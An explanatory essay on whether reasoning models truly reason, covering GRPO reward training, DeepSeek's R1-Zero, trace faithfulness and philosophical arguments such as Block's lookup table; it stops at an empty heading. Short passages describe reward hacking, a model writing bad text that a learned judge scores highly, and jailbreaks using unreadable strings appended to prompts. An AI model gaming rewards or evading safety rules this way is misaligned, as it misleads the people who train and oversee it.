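# Do large language models really reason, or has training only rewarded them for correct answers?

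## How language models are trained to reason with rewards

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. These programs could write fluent essays well before they could reliably solve school word problems. The gap narrowed with reasoning models, which are language models that developers train further to write a long text before they answer. This text looks like someone working the problem out, including false starts. Reasoning models have since done very well at mathematics and programming, and in May 2026 one of OpenAI's solved a famous open research problem, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

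Quanta Magazine starts from the everyday meaning of reasoning, which is reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. Researchers disagree about whether large language models do this. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the model reasons like a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls the text of this apparent reasoning "mumblings". Much of the disagreement stems from how developers train the models, which is simpler than the word "reasoning" suggests.

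### Tokens, base models and traces

A language model works on tokens, typically short words or pieces of longer ones, from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The loop ends when the model produces a special end marker or the sequence reaches a length limit.

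To predict the next token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read as they would a sentence. It uses a much larger set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn text into activations and activations into probabilities. Training changes the weights, but they stay fixed while people use the model.

The first and by far the largest part of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token. Developers feed the model existing text and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, a significant volume of written-out reasoning,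 and many answers from OpenAI's models that had ended up on the web.

A base model continues documents, so it may not answer a question it is given. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no added text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, tending to continue the text instead. It answered more often when given a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers.

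The text a model writes before its final answer is called the trace, or chain of thought. Each new token is added to the input for the next step, so the answer can depend on the trace just as it depends on the question. For example, a model that has written "8 + 4" can use those symbols when it computes the sum. It can also reuse activations from earlier tokens, but the text so far fully determines those activations.

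### From a prompting trick to a training method

In 2022, researchers found that language models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better, with no change to their weights, when the prompt included a few examples of written-out reasoning or just the words "Let's think step by step". In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first prominent model trained to write such text unprompted and then continue from it.

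OpenAI published only summaries of o1's reasoning traces, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since done the same with their models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released two models with full traces and an account of the method, which researchers outside the companies could finally study. One such researcher, quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, called one of the models "quite influential". Much of the public evidence on reasoning models still comes from DeepSeek's models or from smaller ones that academics trained in the same way.

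DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, directly to the base model. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the model meant for users, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of example conversations with readable thinking, then applied reward training, then trained on a selection of good outputs, and then applied reward training again. On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero scored 77.9% and R1 scored 79.8%. R1-Zero is better evidence of what rewards do by themselves, because DeepSeek didn't train the base model on any human-written solutions before applying them.

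### The training, step by step

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. A "policy" is a rule for picking actions, which here means the model picking tokens. For each question with a checkable answer, the model writes a group of separate attempts, each with a trace and a final answer. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

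Next, a checker scores each attempt. For math problems, the model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and the checker compares it with the known answer. For programming problems, the checker runs the code against test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* says a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. R1-Zero also earned a formatting reward for putting its trace between the right tags. This reward counted as much as the one for accuracy, and neither depended on what the trace contained.

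A raw score of 1 carries little information if every attempt got 1. GRPO therefore compares each attempt with its own group and computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a question and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If all 8 attempts earn the formatting reward, it doesn't affect these values, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount.

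The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard question thus gets a large push, and so does a rare failure on an easy one.

Finally, the algorithm updates the weights, giving every token in an attempt the advantage of the whole attempt. If the advantage is positive, the update makes each of those tokens more probable given the text before it, and if it is negative, less probable. To keep the changes modest, the algorithm caps the credit it gives for moving a probability away from its old value in a single update, and adds a small penalty for differing from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then writes fresh attempts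 at new questions, and the cycle repeats.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), from Kambhampati's group, argue that "reinforcement learning" overstates what this training does. The hard part of reinforcement learning is usually credit assignment, working out which of many actions led to the reward, and GRPO skips it by giving all tokens the same share. The researchers replaced GRPO with a simpler method that sorts the model's own attempts into right and wrong, then makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less, weighting both equally. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 91.5% with this method and 92.1% with GRPO. The gap was wider for a much smaller model on a puzzle that involves making a target number from given numbers, about 66% against 71%. One could object that the simpler method is still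 a basic kind of reinforcement learning, because it samples from the current model and penalizes failures. Either way, the experiment suggests that most of the improvement comes from using the model's own attempts and a reliable checker, and much less from the finer details of the formula.

### What the reward cannot see

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and no attempt has an advantage over any other, so the model learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that never produces a correct answer gives the algorithm no signal. All six of their base models could already solve some of the questions within eight tries, and Guo and colleagues credit the reasoning text in the base model's training data for the plausible attempts that the rewards then sort into right and wrong. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reward training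 teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones appear more reliably, which they call elicitation. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

The checker also doesn't examine how an attempt reached its answer. Suppose the question is what 15% of 80 is. In one attempt, the model writes that 10% is 8, half of that is 4, and the total is 12. In another, it writes that 10% is 9, half of that is 3, and the total is 12. If these are the two correct attempts in the group of eight, every token in both gets +1.73, including those stating that half of 9 is 3. In a third attempt, the model gets 8 and then 4, but adds them incorrectly to get 13. Every token in that attempt gets −0.58, so the two correct steps become less probable along with the wrong one.

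Errors rarely cancel out to give a correct answer, so sound steps reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. Over millions of attempts, training should therefore favour sound steps on average. But Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that nothing in the procedure guarantees a correct trace, and only experiments can show whether the steps do improve.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step. A process reward would catch a mistake like "half of 9 is 3", but someone or something has to judge every step. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive. A second model trained to imitate their judgements is cheaper, but the model being trained may learn to write bad text that the judge scores highly, a problem called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using learned judges,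 whether of outcomes or of steps, on reasoning tasks. They had seen reward hacking elsewhere in the project, in a run where a learned reward for human preferences kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming problems.

### Longer traces and the "aha moment"

During training, R1-Zero's average single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the developers took the most common answer among several attempts. The average human competitor scores about 38%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from roughly 55% to 90%.

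The traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and more of them included passages that check a result or try another approach. The DeepSeek-AI team (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one trace, partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and restarted the derivation. The team saw this as a model developing advanced strategies that nobody had taught it, given only the right incentives.

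Some of the excitement has not held up. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, on 500 MATH questions and found that it already wrote "Aha!", "wait" and offers to verify the problem. One answer, on Pascal's triangle, contains the stage direction "awkward silence" followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This is hardly surprising given what was in the training data. Reward training made such passages more common but did not introduce them.

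The word counts also need care because they don't adjust for length, and the text got much longer. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers to MATH questions are about eight times as long as the base model's, so a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words could mostly be a result of longer answers. The late surge of "wait" also falls close to step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt and both length and accuracy jumped.

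Liu and colleagues tested whether self-reflection makes R1-Zero's answers more accurate. They took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained self-reflection with those that didn't. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Comparing answers to the same question is the right method because hard questions prompt both more reflection and more mistakes.

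d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at far more text, over a million traces from models that they trained with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. They had another model, GPT-4o, mark each trace in which the strategy changed midway. Such shifts turned up in about 6.3% of traces, did not become more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy. As evidence about R1-Zero this is weaker than the numbers suggest. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and learned little: the main one went from 31% to 35% in mathematics, so there was not much improvement for an "aha" to explain. The same study also found that reconsidering can pay. When the researchers told a model to reconsider and had it try again on the questions where its token probabilities had shown the most uncertainty,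 accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems rose by 8.4 points.

Kambhampati and colleagues object to this whole reading. They argue that a person says "aha" to mark a sudden internal change, whereas a model that has just written "aha" differs from the model a moment earlier only in having one more token in its input. This is a good argument against treating the word as an event, but a weaker one against the idea that something relevant came before it. The model computed the activations behind "wait" from text with a possible mistake in it, and those activations may register the mistake. Researchers would have to examine the activations to find out.

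DeepSeek presented the growing length of its model's responses as the model learning to use more thinking time. Samineni and colleagues attribute it to the usual form of GRPO, which divides an attempt's advantage by the number of tokens in it. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 then carries a penalty of 0.0058 on each token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. The division therefore favours longer attempts when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct. In their number-puzzle experiment, wrong answers grew much longer while correct ones grew only slightly, and when they trained on correct attempts alone, length stayed flat.

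Liu and colleagues independently found the same bias and removed it by dropping the division by length. Wrong answers became considerably shorter and accuracy held up. Length still rose with the reward, but less sharply. In R1-Zero, correct answers also grew, from about 620 characters to about 4,970, even though the bias, acting on correct answers alone, would shorten them. The same weights produce correct and wrong answers, so pressure towards longer wrong answers might also lengthen correct ones. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length, so it isn't clear that R1-Zero's training had the bias in the form its critics analyse. Most likely, the bias explains much of the padding in wrong answers, especially in the open replications, and some of the growth comes from longer traces reaching correct answers more often, though length is a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

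### Three questions in one

"Is it real reasoning?" runs together at least three questions, and the arithmetic example is enough to pull them apart.

One question is whether the model can solve the problem and others like it that it has not seen. The checker in reward training measures only this ability, and by this measure the attempt that halves 9 and gets 3 is a success. Another question is whether the trace is valid, meaning that its steps are correct and lead logically to the answer. Anyone who knows arithmetic can judge this without access to the model. Kambhampati and colleagues' main argument is about validity. They ask whether the solution follows from the text in some logical way, not whether the text resembles human thought, which they regard as hard to define.

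A trace is faithful if it reflects the information and steps the model actually used. Suppose "15% of 80 is 12" appeared many times in a model's training data, and the model writes out the 8 and the 4 correctly but produces the 12 from memory. The trace is valid and the answer is correct, but the trace doesn't show where the answer came from. If a model instead uses the incorrect 9 and 3 it wrote, its trace is faithful but invalid. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by reading the text. They have to examine the model's activations, or change the question or the trace and see what happens to the answer. If cutting or changing the trace changes the answer, the trace is causally important, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

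Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, separated these points when Quanta Magazine asked what researchers know. She said that the training works, that the text a model writes is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside it, and that a lot of that text can be removed. Public arguments about reasoning models often fail to separate these points. Bubeck can point to a solved research problem and Kambhampati to a trace full of errors without contradicting each other.

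## The view that models reason because they solve problems that need reasoning

Bubeck's case rests on results, and people usually judge each other's reasoning by results too. A teacher who sets an unfamiliar geometry problem and gets a correct proof back concludes that the student can reason, without knowing what went on in the student's head. Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

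1. Some problems are too new or too varied for a system to solve by recalling stored answers.
2. Language models solve problems of this kind.
3. Any process that reliably takes a system from premises to sound new conclusions is reasoning.
4. So language models reason.

This argument does not depend on the trace, so it would still hold if a model wrote nonsense before its answers but got new problems right.

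Recall can't explain every correct answer. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ multiplication questions with two ten-digit numbers, over five million times the number of tokens in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text, so a system that gets arbitrary ones right can't be looking them up. OpenAI's model also solved a research problem in May 2026 whose solution can't have been in any training text, because nobody had found one. But ruling out recall may not be enough to show reasoning, because a system could also combine pieces of remembered solutions into an answer that nobody had written before. Kambhampati thinks this is roughly what models do. Whether it would count as reasoning depends on the definition, and the one above is broad.

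### Reasoning as behaviour

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026), an ethicist and a language-technology researcher, define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that it can be "purely behavioral". A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud. Since its own text becomes part of its input, it can try an approach, find a mistake in what it wrote and change course, and so end up with information it did not start with. The linguist Emily Bender and her coauthors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for systems that string likely words together without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie argue that the phrase no longer fits, because a parrot learns nothing from its own utterances.

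Kempt and Lavie concede that models have no sensory experience of the world to check their words against, and that they lack common sense, so a question that merely resembles a familiar one can mislead them badly. One wrong step can also spoil every step after it. They agree that the result is brittle and fundamentally different from human reasoning at its best. But people often fall short of that standard too. Children copy others before they grasp the principles, adults rely on habit and rules of thumb, and few people reason as well as Aristotle, Newton or the mathematician Terence Tao have in their fields. A definition of reasoning that required a full understanding of every step would exclude most human reasoning as well.

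This shows that reasoning doesn't require full understanding, but not that imitating its outward form is enough. Kempt and Lavie's account also depends more on the model's internal process than "purely behavioral" suggests, because a model learns from its own output only if its later text depends on what it wrote earlier. Only experiments can settle whether it does. They also describe training as rewarding a logically sound path to the answer. That may be true when people rank whole solutions, but it isn't true of an outcome reward like R1-Zero's.

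Bubeck claims more than they do. He was the lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in language models, and Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes his debate with Bender over whether chatbots really understand. He made his remark about the model reasoning like a human when Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's mathematical result had needed outside help, such as from Lean, a program that checks proofs. He answered that people don't use Lean when they reason. In that context, his claim is that the model did the work in its own trace. It would be a stronger claim to say that the model approached the problem as a mathematician would. Solving the problem doesn't show that, and outsiders can't check the trace for it, because OpenAI released only a summary that two experts had rewritten with help from another of its models.

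Some people reject the behavioural definition because they think reasoning needs a conscious mind. The blogger Masley (2026) answers them in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* by separating two meanings of "conscious". Phenomenal consciousness is the felt experience of being someone. Access consciousness means only that information in one part of a system is available to many other parts, and an outsider could describe it completely in terms of information flow. Masley argues that thinking mostly needs neither kind, and that when it does need consciousness, it needs only access consciousness, which current models can have. Words that once described only living things can also describe machines. Nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts a pallet, and "computer" was a job title before it meant a machine.

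Masley also responds to people who think the dispute is only about words. Those who say that a model can't really think usually also make predictions, above all that it will fail on unfamiliar problems, where repeating what it has learned is not enough. If that prediction is wrong, refusing to say that the model thinks misleads people about what it can do, just as saying so would mislead them if the prediction were right.

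The forklift comparison assumes that reasoning is like lifting, where anything that raises a pallet has lifted it, whatever the mechanism. Højer (2025) denies this in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Standard definitions describe reasoning as a process of thinking about something logically and systematically, but language model researchers have come to use the word for a format of output. Højer describes a model as a Markov kernel, a rule that turns the current text into probabilities for the next token and uses no other history. Training fits this rule to the statistics of text, and nothing in the training enforces logic.

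Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic. First, rewording a question without changing its logic should shift the model's probabilities by at most a small amount, ε. Second, if y follows from x by a rule of logic, a model given x should assign y a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Models often fail such tests. In Højer's view, passing them would show only that a model's statistics were stable, and "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalizing from data, would be a better word than "reasoning" for what the model does.

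The Markov description is accurate, but as an argument against reasoning it rules out too much. A program that checks proofs by strict rules, on a computer with finite memory, also moves from each state to the next by a fixed rule, yet it follows logic. Reward training also pushes a model towards correct answers, not just likely text. Still, nothing guarantees that a model will be consistent. A defender of the behavioural definition can accept this, because the definition also requires reliability, and Højer's two measures are a reasonable way to test for it.

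### Block's lookup table

A machine that behaves perfectly but plainly doesn't think is a harder case for the behavioural definition. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Suppose programmers list every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible and store the list in a machine. When a user types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that opens with it and prints the second sentence. When the user answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on. Its replies always make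 sense, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He does not require that process to be human, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians with quite different insides could be intelligent. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, though he admits that he can't say exactly what this is. The real fault is not copying, since the same machine would be no smarter if a cosmic accident had produced it.

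The obvious reply is that nobody could build the thing. Block himself considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could support. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations to store, so the limit is:

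seconds of conversation = log₂(bits of storage) ÷ bits of conversation per second

At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second. A memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), would hold around 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 610, which corresponds to 36.6 seconds of speech. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the memory lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A memory ten times as wide would raise the 36.6-second limit by only 0.6 seconds.

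Reasoning models write traces of thousands of tokens and run on ordinary data-centre hardware, so they can't be tables of this kind. The programmers would also have to solve any unsolved problem before they could put its answer in the table.

Block replied to the point about size that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a machine need only be logically possible to refute such a claim. Alan Turing had proposed judging machines by whether a questioner could tell their typed answers from a person's. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) reports Copeland and Proudfoot's rejoinder that Turing was not offering a definition and needed his claim to hold only in the actual world. Someone who says that today's language models reason can make the same argument.

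McDermott questions whether the table is stupid at all. In his example, an automatic procedure takes a working computer model of a human mind, computes in advance everything it would say, and stores the results in a table. The table would be an optimized version of that mind, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it whatever mental states the original had. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, also accepts that a lookup machine could think, because on his view cognition consists in how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. It seems more natural to say that the thinking happened while the procedure was filling the table, and that the machine afterwards only reads out the results. Even Pelczar's view wouldn't settle whether language models think, since their inputs and outputs differ greatly from a brain's. He thinks nobody can yet judge whether existing models are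 cognitive agents.

Block's objection still has some force even if no one can build his machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition of intelligence so that a system must give its sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. People who argue that models reason make the same concession in their first premise, because stressing that recall can't solve these problems means agreeing that the process matters. Solved problems are then evidence, possibly very strong evidence, that a model reasons, but reasoning doesn't consist in solving them.

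Physics also allows a system to mix stored answers with other methods. Block suggested that a fairly small number of stored conversations, together with a "bag of tricks", might do as well in conversation as most people, who get bored and lose track. McDermott objects, fairly, that a vaguely imagined set of tricks proves nothing. But a language model could plausibly combine stored patterns, shortcuts and general methods, and we would then have to ask which of them produced a given answer.

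### Right for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell worries about mixtures of this kind. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she offers the cautionary tale of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do mathematics in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and was usually right. He was watching the people around him, who tensed and relaxed without noticing it as he approached the correct number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans failed.

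A simple arithmetic rule can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a system finds 15% of a number by dividing it by 10 and adding 4. For 80 it gets 12, which is correct. For 60 it gets 10, but the correct answer is 9. The second question exposes this rule, but a subtler rule might pass every test anyone thought to set and fail later. One of Mitchell's studies provides a real example. Reasoning models did very well on visual puzzles designed to test reasoning, partly by using what the study calls surface-level shortcuts.

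Hans, unlike Block's machine, failed once someone changed the conditions. A defender of the behavioural definition can therefore say that Hans never met it, because he wasn't reliable. That is a fair answer, but it makes the claim that models reason depend on how widely researchers have varied the problems, which a list of successes doesn't show. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people should want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

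Mitchell herself says that how much the reasons for a model's success matter depends on what the model is used for. Her example is AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It relies on immensely complex statistical associations that nobody has identified, but biologists use it because its predictions seem to work. Bubeck takes a similar view of language models. He wants them to be useful and to speed up research, and he finds it more productive to discuss what they can do than to explain their successes away. This view is hard to fault in mathematics, where a proof that has been checked is correct however it was found.

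Many answers can't be checked this way. If a model recommends a treatment or assesses a legal argument, a user may have little besides the model's stated reasons to judge it by, and a good record in mathematics is weak evidence that those reasons are sound. Mitchell wants models to get the right answer for the right reason "so you can trust these things", including in fields where nobody can verify the result. Even when a user can check an answer, the check covers only that answer. To trust the next one unchecked, the user needs some reason to think that whatever produced the first will work again.

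AlphaFold also complicates the definition of reasoning. It predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, often correctly, including for proteins whose shape nobody had worked out. If any process that reliably leads to sound new conclusions is reasoning, then AlphaFold reasons, and so does a pocket calculator. One can accept this, but then saying that language models reason means little more than that they get things right. The definition could also require reasoning to proceed through steps that support the conclusion, which is closer to what most people mean by the word. Whether a model reasons would then depend on what steps it takes, which a list of solved problems doesn't show.

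## The view that models retrieve and imitate reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models solve hard problems. When Quanta Magazine asked him about the one that OpenAI's model solved in May 2026, he said, "We are in wondrous times." But he doubts that the models solve them by reasoning. He suggests instead that they piece together something close to an answer from what they absorbed in training, and imitate the look of intermediate steps.

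### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. A database returns exact copies of its records, while a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text. It therefore can't be relied on to reproduce even a text it was trained on exactly, and it also produces combinations that nobody wrote. Kambhampati thinks this mixing explains both the apparent creativity of language models and their invented facts.

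He contrasts this with principled reasoning, such as a planning program's search for a sequence of actions that provably reaches a goal. A good hunch doesn't count as principled reasoning unless the person or program can also establish that it is correct. His example is the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to work out an answer, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has in effect been trained on nearly all of those lists.

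To separate the two, his group disguised some planning problems by changing the names of the actions and objects but not the logic. GPT-4 gave correct plans for about 30% of the original problems in Blocks World, a standard test in which a program must restack blocks into a given arrangement. Its accuracy fell sharply on the disguised problems, which ordinary planning programs solved without trouble. GPT-4 dates from 2023, before reasoning models, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

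Reasoning models do much better, and Kambhampati and colleagues attribute this to reward training, which moves the checking of answers into the training period. In an older arrangement, a language model proposes answers and a separate program rejects the bad ones. A model trained with rewards proposes fewer answers that the checker would reject, which the researchers describe as compiling the checker's signal into the model's parameters.

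They also cite a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists of moving the test part of generate-and-test into the generating part. This is an odd choice for sceptics, because if the saying is right, reward training is a way of producing intelligence. A student who does a thousand marked exercises also absorbs her teacher's verdicts into her habits, and nobody concludes that she can't reason. Kambhampati's 2024 paper contains a possible reply. He wrote that an earlier kind of training, on solved planning problems, turns planning into a memory task, so that a model's guesses improve but remain guesses.

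His account fits the fact that models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where checkers are easy to build. He told Quanta Magazine that a model can do well there without learning a general procedure, if it has absorbed enough examples of what the steps look like to piece together a plausible result. He places approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching, a milder position than the word "mumblings" suggests.

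### The trace as an addition to the prompt

If a model is only retrieving, it is puzzling that writing a trace first should help. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they shake something loose. The position paper puts the idea as an inequality:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here T is the task as the user typed it, and PA ("prompt augmentation") is extra text added to it. LLM(x) is what the model writes when given x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the extra text than without it. The most useful extra text depends on the task and the model, so the researchers write it as a function, PA = f_θ(T, LLM), where θ stands for numbers set during training. On this view, a reasoning model has learned to produce this extra text itself.

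Suppose a model correctly answers "what is 15% of 80?" in six attempts out of ten, and in nine out of ten when the text "10% is 8, and half of that is 4" comes first. That text is a good augmentation, and so is a string of gibberish with the same effect, because the inequality does not require PA to be true or even readable. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that people have gotten around models' safety rules by adding unreadable strings to their prompts. In the group's own experiments, small models trained on traces swapped between mazes solved mazes at least as well as models trained on the correct traces.

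The inequality is also consistent with the trace being meaningful. A person's rough work on paper satisfies it too, and the text about 8 and 4 may help because it contains the two numbers to add. Both sides can therefore accept the inequality and still disagree about why a particular piece of added text helps. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the trace brings a problem closer to those in the training data, but they call the idea speculative.

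Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that it makes no sense to him that a model would describe its steps before answering, because that is a much harder task than guessing the solution. This is plausible for a question like the capital of France, but for long multiplication, guessing is probably harder. A model can do only so much computation before each token, and a trace spreads the work over many tokens. Højer, who is also a sceptic, accepts a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that writing a trace lets a model solve some kinds of problem that it could not solve without one.

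The position paper adds that making traces readable lowers accuracy, citing a drop in the accuracy of DeepSeek's model when the company trained it on tidy English traces. The finished R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024, so any loss didn't last on every test.

Kambhampati and colleagues object to users reading a trace as an explanation of the answer. They don't object to research on how traces help the model, and they say it is beyond dispute that traces improve performance. They allow that some passages may look like sound reasoning, but say the resemblance may be accidental, since the training text is full of people's written reasoning. Their objection doesn't cover the commands a model sends to other software, such as a request to run a calculation, because that software must be able to interpret them.

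Their practical worry is that traces lead people to trust answers they shouldn't. In one of the group's studies, people saw a model's answers to questions they could not check themselves. Those who also saw the trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept the answer even when it was wrong.

### Arguments from what reasoning is

Kambhampati makes a claim about how models work, which new experiments could disprove. Other sceptics argue from the definition of reasoning, so their case depends less on any one experiment.

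Højer traces how researchers came to use "reasoning" for a format of output. The 2019 paper on GPT-2 called the model a multitask learner, and the 2020 paper on GPT-3 called that model a few-shot learner, able to pick up a task from a few examples. Papers from 2022 called models reasoners when they wrote out their steps. Højer also quotes a survey that defines formal reasoning as following rules and informal reasoning as relying on intuition, experience and common sense. He concludes that researchers in the field have no clear idea what they mean by "reasoning".

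Højer's opponents could cite the survey just as well. People do call informal reasoning "reasoning", and a system that learned from statistics might be capable of it. Højer's argument works only if reasoning is defined strictly, as logical and systematic.

Højer also stresses that a model with a trace is still optimized to give the most likely next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of argument the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. It also overlooks the later training that optimizes a model for other things. A pupil whose teacher marks only final answers may still learn long division, and researchers have to study the trained model to find out whether it has learned anything comparable. This objection doesn't refute Højer's more modest point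 that nothing in the training guarantees logical consistency.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what philosophers call abduction, the step from an effect to a possible cause. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it rained. Inference to the best explanation also compares possible causes. If a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window, there may have been a burglary, or a friend may have borrowed the laptop and climbed out. A broken lock would make burglary the better explanation.

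Models also appear to perform abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation. Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then say that the battery is more likely, as a mechanic might. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model hasn't compared the two explanations. In their view, it is following a pattern in written explanations, which often end by choosing a favourite, usually the battery when a car won't start in the cold. They say that models have a stochastic core, meaning one based on probabilities and chance, and only appear to perform abduction. Scientists test the hypotheses they propose, but models by themselves only propose them. Models also tend to offer an explanation when a careful person would say "I'm not sure".

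The word "stochastic" supports this argument less than it seems to. The software picks a token at random only after the model has computed the probabilities, and the model does the same computation when a user sets the software to always take the most probable token. Floridi and colleagues would still call the process stochastic, because training started from random weights and found correlations. But how a system was trained doesn't settle what it now computes. Their point about testing is better, though it applies more to a model that writes one paragraph and stops than to one that writes a candidate answer, tries it out and drops it. They reply that such a trace is only more token completion, but Millière and Buckner's objection applies here too.

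Floridi and colleagues also suggest two possible reasons why models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks. The models may have trained on many similar examples, or they may combine several learned approaches that work better together than any one does alone. In either case, they would fail on a puzzle with a real twist. OpenAI's solution to an open research problem counts heavily against the first explanation, but not against the second.

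### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

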